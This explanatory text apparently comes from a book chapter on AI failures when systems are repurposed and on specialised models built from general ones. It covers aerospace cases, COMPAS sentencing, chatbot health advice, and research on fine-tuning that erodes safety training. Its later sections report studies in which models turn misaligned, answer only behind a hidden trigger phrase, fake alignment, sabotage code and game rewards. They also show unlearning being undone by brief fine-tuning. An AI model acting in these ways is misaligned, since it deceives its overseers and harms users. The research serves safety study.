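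A general model can also apply a habit where it makes no sense while remaining fluent. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of working out a sum after asking the user for two unknown values. It handled sums with one or three unknowns well. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer once the user had replied. This mistake was harmless and easy to spot, but a needless assumption in a long medical summary would be much harder to spot because it reads as smoothly as a sound one.

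## When a system is used for something it was not built for

In a distribution shift, the world changes while the system's job stays the same. People can also change the job by giving a system a new purpose, moving it to a new setting or letting it control more than before. The premise that people use a narrow system only for its task then fails. Such a change often causes a distribution shift too, because a new setting produces new inputs. But it begins with a decision, and someone could ask for new tests at that point. In two well-documented aerospace cases, nobody tested the new use adequately. Both involved conventional software, which doesn't learn from data.

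### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4.

The software ran on a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, an alignment routine works out which way is down and which way is north, on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a late pause in the countdown would not force the crew to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. This feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons". The accident then unfolded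 in five steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, which made one of the alignment routine's values unusually large.
2. The software tried to convert this value into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large and the conversion failed.
3. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
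4. The failed unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow, the boosters broke away and the self-destruct system fired.

Engineers had found seven values that might cause a conversion error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that those three could not get too large. They were right about the value that later failed as long as it was used on Ariane 4, whose trajectory never brought it near the limit. Ariane 4's successful flights therefore gave no information about the failure rate on Ariane 5's trajectory.

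The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

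### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing engineers gave a piece of software more authority within the same aircraft. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by automatically moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

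According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

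This change also let MCAS run for longer. It moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so the original version, limited to 0.6 degrees, would stop after about 2.2 seconds. The new version, limited to 2.5 degrees, could run for about 9.3 seconds. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted movement within three seconds. The original version would have finished by then, but the new one could continue for another six seconds. If the pilots countered the movement with their electric trim switches, MCAS reset and could start again five seconds later.

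Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted activation went up to the old limit of 0.6 degrees, never to the new limit of 2.5. Its engineers discussed repeated activation but judged it no worse than a single activation. They rated the hazard as "major", a category that did not require a fault tree.

An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, had more safeguards. It could move the stabiliser only once per activation, took readings from at least two sensors, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors caused MCAS to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

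Boeing says it told regulators several times about extending MCAS to low speeds, and that their staff observed it in flight tests. But an international review found that the company had not updated its certification plans and some safety documents to describe the change. On the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the US regulator for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew.

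The extension was only part of the cause. In 2012, well before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, so the original version was already hazardous if pilots reacted slowly.

### What carries over to learned systems

A learned system can also depend on facts about its first setting, but its developers may not know which ones. After the Ariane accident, the board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check the range of every value. This was feasible because programmers had defined each value. A neural network may contain billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything an engineer could name. Nobody decided that the pneumonia detectors should rely on differences between hospitals, so nobody wrote that dependence into a specification.

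Errors are also easier to miss in a learned system. Ariane's software detected the error, although its response was disastrous. A learned model usually produces an ordinary-looking answer to any input it can process, including one from a setting it doesn't suit. Repairs are less certain too. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure in simulation and identified the faulty conversion. When the Go programs were retrained on the attacks that had beaten them, they remained vulnerable to slightly different ones.

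But a network trained on varied data, unlike a 16-bit integer with its fixed limit, may do reasonably well at a task nobody planned for. Generalisation can make reuse safer, but it also makes reuse more tempting, because the first few trials are likely to go well even though they provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Risk scores at sentencing

People can misapply a system even when its inputs and accuracy haven't changed. For example, Northpointe designed COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Courts later began to use its scores in sentencing.

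The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes one such case. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report that gave the judge these scores warned that they were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

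A score can be useful for one decision and unsuitable for another because the cost of a mistake differs. Let *r* be the chance that someone will reoffend, *B* the benefit of intervening if they would, and *C* the cost of intervening if they would not. On average, intervening does more good than harm when

*r* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the intervention is a treatment programme and *B* is four times *C*, treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent. If the intervention is prison and *C* is four times *B*, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A person with a 50 per cent risk should therefore get the treatment but not the prison sentence, even though the score is equally accurate for both decisions. The calculation leaves out other purposes of a sentence, such as punishment, which a risk score does not measure.

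The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. It upheld Loomis's sentence because other factors supported it and the score had not been decisive. The case shows that a written warning may not keep a tool to its original purpose, but it doesn't establish that the score harmed Loomis, because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

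COMPAS was being used in a new setting as well as for a new purpose. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the court noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population. The vendor, equivant, had little reason to object to the wider use. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company welcomes the ruling as allowing the state to keep using COMPAS to aid judges, though it describes the product as a tool for treatment and supervision decisions.

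### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the portability trap. People fall into it when they don't see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. The paper traces the trap partly to the training of programmers, who learn to value code that others can reuse anywhere. Machine learning encourages the same habit because it groups problems by their mathematical form. Predicting whether someone will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee means sorting people into two groups each time, so the same method appears to suit all three.

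Mistakes have very different consequences, though. If software wrongly passes a job applicant, the employer may waste time on an interview, but if it wrongly labels a defendant as dangerous, a court may keep that person locked up. Even two courts may differ enough that a tool suited to one doesn't suit the other.

Selbst and colleagues also explain why methods for handling distribution shift don't solve the problem. These methods represent a new setting as a change in the statistical relationship between inputs and answers, which leaves out what a judge will do with a score. For example, a developer might guarantee that a tool treats racial groups similarly if judges follow certain thresholds, but the guarantee may not hold if judges follow the tool's recommendations only some of the time.

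They write about fairness, and they argue from examples without measuring how often reuse causes harm. The reasoning applies to accidents too, because a safety test also depends on what people do with the output. This doesn't mean reuse is always a mistake. A tool that reads postcodes can probably move from one delivery company to another without much trouble, because the correct answer and its use stay the same.

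### New uses without new software

Reusing these older systems took work. Engineers had to build the guidance unit into a new rocket, Boeing had to change its code, and Wisconsin had to adopt COMPAS and train staff to use it. That work limited the number of new uses and gave reviewers a chance to object, even if they didn't always take it.

A general-purpose chatbot removes most of this work. Someone who has been using one to write emails can ask it about chest pain a minute later, without buying anything, changing any code or telling anyone. Nobody has to validate the new use first, and the developer may learn of it only by analysing the chatbot's logs later. Hoffmann observes that general-purpose models are easy to misuse because they do so many tasks well. She is writing about malicious users, but the same versatility makes it easy for well-meaning people to use the models in settings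 where nobody has tested them.

### Health questions

Health is the clearest case. OpenAI reported in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care, and such questions make up more than 5 per cent of all messages. These questions include some about insurance and bills, so many are not medically risky. OpenAI now encourages this use and launched a dedicated health feature in January 2026, but people were asking ChatGPT about their health long before that.

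Some of this use is high-stakes. ChatGPT began as a general research preview, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models help ordinary people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

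| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Under 35% | Under 45% |

The people with chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. About 47 per cent of the control group named one, mostly using ordinary web searches. Participants often left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good suggestions with bad ones. The study shows that a model's accuracy on complete, well-written cases can greatly overstate how much it helps a person at home. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with real users could show whether they do.

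There is less evidence of injury. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what the chatbot had advised. When they asked ChatGPT themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

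A single case can't establish a rate, and nobody has published a reliable count of the injuries that chatbot health advice has caused or prevented. OpenAI found that about seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, so some users would otherwise have had no advice.

### Khlaaf's argument

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf considers the missing validation a fundamental problem. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that a system's safety can be assessed only against a defined use. She proposes that AI developers adopt the operational design domain from driverless cars, which means stating where and how a system is meant to work before anyone evaluates its risks. A general-purpose model has no such domain. It has too many possible applications and associated hazards to assess, so nobody can give adequate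 assurance that it is safe for critical work. The rule of three supports part of her argument, since it gives no bound for a kind of use that the tests left out.

One could object that society already trusts generalists. A newly qualified doctor will meet cases that no examiner anticipated, yet we accept a licence as evidence of competence. The comparison depends on how well an examination predicts performance at work. Long experience and supervised practice help to connect doctors' exam results to their performance. Bean and colleagues found that chatbots did much better at answering a complete medical case than at helping a member of the public. Better evidence that a model's abilities carry over from tests to use would weaken Khlaaf's argument.

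Her argument still allows a general-purpose model in a product if the developer has defined one use for the product and tested the model for that use, but it rules out treating a good general record as a safety case for every use.

### Whether rules can restore the boundary

Developers reply that they can restrict a general-purpose model without rebuilding it. They can forbid certain uses in their terms of service, add warnings to answers, write a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before a conversation) and train the model to refuse some requests. Some of these measures are much more reliable than others.

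Terms of use are the weakest safeguard, because they don't change what the model can do. Since October 2025, OpenAI's policies have barred people from using its services to provide tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence, unless a suitable professional is involved. The company said this did not change ChatGPT's behaviour, and the chatbot kept answering health questions. Dobbe argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary users to recognise a malfunction, and that once developers know how people use a system, they can foresee the resulting harms and should take responsibility for preventing them.

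In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested successive language models on medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for models from 2022 to under 1 per cent for those from 2025. More accurate answers may need fewer warnings, but users also lose a reminder that they are using the tool for a purpose that may never have been validated.

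System prompts influence behaviour, though their effect can fade as a conversation continues. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that two popular models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Those models are several generations old, so the result is a reason to test for drift but doesn't give a current failure rate.

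Safety training has a similar weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where a distressed user may most need them. Two months later, it reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9 per cent is not the failure rate in everyday use. The improvement is large, but the safeguards still depend on the model recognising what kind of conversation it is in.

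Ordinary software can enforce a firmer limit. If a delivery company's bot accepts only a tracking number and returns one of ten prepared replies, a customer can't get dosing advice from it. But the company then loses the open-ended conversation that was probably its reason for using a general-purpose model.

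## Specialised products built on general models

A company can train a general-purpose model further on specialised material and sell the result as a medical or coding model, instead of restricting the model with instructions and filters. This training mostly adds to what the model can do and rarely removes anything. The assumption that a specialised system has limited abilities therefore usually fails for these products, even though their names suggest they can do only one job.

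Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers typically make a specialised language model by adapting a general one, and only occasionally train one from scratch.

### From general text to a medical model

Developers usually build a specialised model in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and show the network a huge amount of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce

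loss = −Σ ln *p*(next token | text so far).

The correct token adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.6 if the network gave it 1 per cent. Because the text covers almost every subject, the network can lower its loss by learning grammar, chemistry, French, arithmetic and the habits of many kinds of writer.

In fine-tuning, developers continue training a pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights to make the answers in those examples more probable. The training objective covers only this dataset, so it doesn't directly preserve or remove the model's other abilities. They remain unless the weight changes happen to cause damage that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

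In 2023 a team at the Swiss university EPFL built Meditron, a medical model, from Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 had been trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the team trained it on about 48 billion more, mostly from medical papers and guidelines. The added text made up only about 2 per cent of the model's total training text. It included a little general text to prevent forgetting, since a medical model still has to understand ordinary English.

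Many developers change far less than this. A popular method leaves each large table of weights, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In the smallest version, a "rank-1 adapter", *B* and *A* together contain 8,192, about 0.05 per cent as many. The whole base model is still there, and deleting the adapter restores its original behaviour.

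A base model's faults survive specialisation for the same reason its abilities do. If the base model repeats a myth about a vaccine and none of the medical training examples corrects it, the specialised model is likely to repeat it too.

### Safety training that wears off

Chat models also go through safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of this training, even when the new data are harmless.

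They wrote 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on popular public datasets, for one pass each. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct also includes images. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

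| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the Alpaca data, that is a rise from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. Training in larger or noisier steps generally did more damage. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered the rate to 19.7 per cent, but with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent, still about four times its original level.

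Many of the test requests concerned malware or fraud, which is misuse. The accident risk is that a well-meaning developer can remove a safeguard without noticing. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that turns a chatbot into a tutor for high-school students and relies on the original model's safety record, even though that record no longer applies to the product.

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the mechanism may still apply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and other co-authors argued that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model tends to continue as it began, refusing after "I cannot" and helping after "Sure". Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers shifts those opening words. When the group penalised changes to them during fine-tuning, the models kept much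 more of their safety training. This would also explain why a model can lose its refusals but keep its French, since the refusals depend on a small, recent adjustment.

### Emergent misalignment

When a model has lost its refusals, someone still has to make a bad request before it gives a harmful answer. In February 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors reported that a model trained on one narrow task gave harmful answers even to innocent questions about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

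Their dataset contained 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team removed comments and variable names that would have revealed the hole. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these exchanges, then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in one it suggested a large dose of sleeping pills to a bored user.

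| Further training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code, supplied without warning | About 20% |
| The same code, requested for a security class | Close to 0% |
| Secure code | Close to 0% |

The security-class version is the most informative control. The assistant's code was identical and only the user's request differed, so the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on whether supplying the code would betray the user, as it would if done secretly but not if a teacher had asked for it.

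Betley and co-authors also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests far more often than that model did, but it produced more harmful content when nobody had asked for it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which presents a benchmark for these effects, also distinguishes emergent misalignment from the ordinary loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured.

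The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. The eight questions were selected, and on a broader set that the team chose in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed almost no effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which its developer markets as a coding model, showed some, though less than GPT-4o. The *Nature* version reports rates of up to 50 per cent.

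The most worrying result for product testers came from a variant with a trigger. The team trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a certain phrase and secure code otherwise. The trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and hardly any when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have run thousands of questions without finding the problem.

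Few companies would train a product on 6,000 examples of concealed sabotage, so the original experiment does not closely resemble an ordinary accident. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and co-authors came closer by producing the same effect with text instead of code, including bad medical advice. Up to 40 per cent of their models' answers were misaligned, while the models stayed almost fully coherent, and a rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. A badly sourced medical dataset is easier to imagine than a dataset of sabotaged code, although theirs was bad throughout and an ordinary one would contain scattered errors.

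Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research came closer still to normal practice. They gave a model information about ways to cheat in some of the coding environments Anthropic uses, then trained it in those environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its trainers' aims and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, including on the study's own code. Cheating on tests is a common, unwanted side effect of training. But the team had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a company would get this result by accident.

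### Disputed causes and partial remedies

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Suppose a malicious writer is ten times as likely as a helpful one to supply code with a hidden vulnerability, and the model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful writer. After four such examples the odds are even, because 10⁴ is 10,000. The model then imitates the malicious writer on every subject. Training doesn't literally follow this calculation, or 6,000 examples would have produced misaligned answers nearly every time. The explanation still fits the security-class control, since a helpful writer would also supply insecure code to a teacher.

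Some direct evidence supports this account. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

A related explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one. Soligo, Turner and co-authors trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by penalising any change in its answers on other subjects. However, this model needed larger changes to its weights to fit the data equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, hoping to find a model that fitted the narrow data as well as before but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the cause as contested, partly because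 researchers have tested their explanations on different models and training set-ups.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the misalignment is uneven, with some questions getting much worse answers than others. They could predict which ones from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning. If this holds for commercial models, a developer could use the same method to choose test questions in advance.

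Some remedies work well in experiments. The OpenAI researchers restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples. Hubinger's team found an easier remedy, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat but no longer became misaligned elsewhere. As with the security class, the behaviour stays the same but its meaning changes. Standard safety training was less effective. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a company that checked its coding agent only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

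The measured rates are also less reliable than they appear. Studies usually have another language model score the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work from 2026 in which the rate changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. A model damaged by fine-tuning may also give a harmful answer through incompetence. The benchmark therefore compares each fine-tuned model with its original and with a copy fine-tuned on matched harmless data. For example, a model might deceive users in 12 per cent of cases after training on bad advice, compared with 8 per cent for the original and 11 per cent for a copy trained on good advice. The bad advice would then account for only one of the four extra percentage points, and fine-tuning itself for the other three.

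Narrow training can also spread good behaviour, though not yet reliably. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that trained a model on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, about 51,000 attempts at such situations. It improved in subjects outside the training data and became harder to talk into a bad persona. The results were much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

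### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A company could catch insecure code or bad medical advice by reading through its training data before using it, but Alex Cloud and co-authors found a case in which this wouldn't help. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before fine-tuning.

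Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. The team used a teacher with emergent misalignment from training on insecure code and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared base matters. Let both start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the table that describes how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's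 weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the data are about, the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, and they usually move some way towards them. If the two models have different bases, their weights respond differently, the expression is no longer a square, and the step may point anywhere.

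The proof covers one small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments. The experiments' results matter in practice because developers often use one model to write training data for another. If a company uses an earlier product with a hidden fault to write examples for a new product on the same base model, the fault may pass through any filter that checks what the examples say. Using a teacher model from a different family avoids this route, but it doesn't stop the student from copying faults that are visible in the examples.

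### Varied training and reward-seeking

Developers also specialise models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more common. A model trained this way may learn to think about the score. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. It may behave perfectly, for instance by solving a problem properly because it expects a grader to catch a shortcut. The danger is that it may take the shortcut when it concludes that no grader will catch it.

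In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. They use it to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait spread, and have tested it on several training pipelines. They predict that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

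Suppose a developer trains a model on a million attempts. If the attempts are spread over ten environments, each environment gets 100,000, which is plenty for the model to learn tricks specific to it. If they are spread over 10,000 environments, each gets only 100. The model then gets little practice at any local trick, but all million attempts still give it practice at habits that help everywhere.

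An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, works through a simpler model of the same idea. It starts from an equation that biologists use for natural selection. Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and let *a* and *b* be the average scores with and without such reasoning. In its most basic form, the equation is

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*).

Reward-seeking spreads while *a* is larger than *b*. But the model can also get better at each task without thinking about reward, which raises *b* and may end that advantage before *p* has grown much. More environments help reward-seeking if it carries over between them at least as well as ordinary skill does. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win if the training was varied enough.

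The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One is that practising a task without reasoning about reward doesn't improve the model's performance when it does reason about reward. A commenter points out that arithmetic carries over widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should also favour useful general skills like this, which is why developers want it.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed whom it tried to please. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same test to Olmo 3, an open model with published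 versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Neither study varied the number of environments while holding computing power fixed, so they don't directly test the prediction about variety.

If the prediction is right, it supports narrow training. A model that learned one job in one environment would be less likely to pick up a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. But a coding product built on a broadly trained model would not get this advantage, because the underlying model would already have any such habit.

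### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

The obvious solution, training a model only on its one task, is not always possible. Michaud and colleagues studied when it is, and built an artificial puzzle for which a model mostly can't be trained this way.

Each input is a string of ones and zeros. The first few digits are switches that select the subtask, and the other 64 are data. Each of the four easy subtasks is to determine whether a particular set of four data digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The four sets have no digits in common. In the hard subtask, all four switches are on, and the goal is to determine whether all 16 digits together contain an odd or even number of ones.

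Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the easy and hard subtasks, 27 learned the hard one. Another 40 were trained on the hard subtask alone, and none learned it, even after 2 billion examples.

A network trained only on the hard subtask has to find the right 16 digits out of 64, from nearly 500 trillion possible combinations. With only 15 of the right digits, it can do no better than guessing, so training gives almost no signal that it is close. Each easy subtask uses four digits, which gives only about 635,000 possible combinations. Once a network can solve all four easy subtasks, it needs only to combine their answers to solve the hard one. Networks with a second hidden layer learned the hard subtask much faster, which fits the idea that they solve the parts first and then combine them.

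Michaud and colleagues call the puzzle fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a wide range of text. Chess programs are an even clearer case. The result is most relevant to tasks such as diagnosing patients or repairing software, which seem to depend on many simpler skills. For these, a developer may have to train a broad model and then remove what isn't needed.

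### Cutting a general model down

Pruning is the most direct way to make a general model narrow. The developer switches off one part of the network at a time, such as a single neuron, and measures how much worse the network gets at the task it is supposed to keep. The developer then deletes the parts that made the least difference and briefly retrains the rest. If each skill had its own neurons, this would leave a small network with one skill.

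In the puzzle networks, the skills often overlapped. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate hard subtasks, then pruned them to keep only one skill. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The overlap varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point.

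They got a better result by preparing the network before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted subtask and added a penalty,

λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights of each neuron),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. This makes it costly to keep a neuron that contributes little, so the network concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons and lets the others shrink towards zero. In the network they show, they could then prune harder, and no amount of retraining that they tried brought the unwanted skill back.

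Pruning also compared well with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs on the chosen task. In one test, networks had to recognise only even handwritten digits, with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruned networks reached this accuracy with less data than distilled networks of the same size, and only pruning did so consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In a test on language models, where the task was Python code, pruning a Llama model with a billion weights took much less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama.

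Neither comparison shows that the small models were narrow, because Michaud and colleagues tested them only on even digits or Python and not on what else they could still do. One result suggests that the models may have kept many of their other abilities. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python, apparently because there was no separate group of Python neurons to keep.

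How far developers can prune a general model may depend on what its ability consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to extract the few they need. If it comes from one general method of reasoning applied to every task, a small model limited to medicine might need nearly all of that method. Michaud and colleagues do not settle which is the case.

### Unlearning and filtering

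Pruning tries to keep one ability and discard the rest, whereas in unlearning the developer picks a subject and trains the model to do badly at it. Nathaniel Li and co-authors introduced a widely used unlearning method in 2024 and tested it on hazardous biology. Their model's score on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 64 to 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its general knowledge score dropped by only one point.

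Unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Later that year, Łucki and co-authors showed that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples could bring most of it back. This is a serious weakness even if nobody intends harm, because a customer who fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose might unknowingly undo the unlearning, much as fine-tuning on harmless datasets undid safety training in Qi and colleagues' work.

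Distillation can make the removal more lasting. In 2025, Lee and co-authors took a model that had been through unlearning, added noise to its weights and trained the result to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Since those outputs no longer showed the unwanted knowledge, the new model had little chance to learn it, and retraining brought it back much more slowly. The method needed 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power of retraining from scratch. This is far more than unlearning alone needs, and may be too much for a company that only wants to adapt someone else's model.

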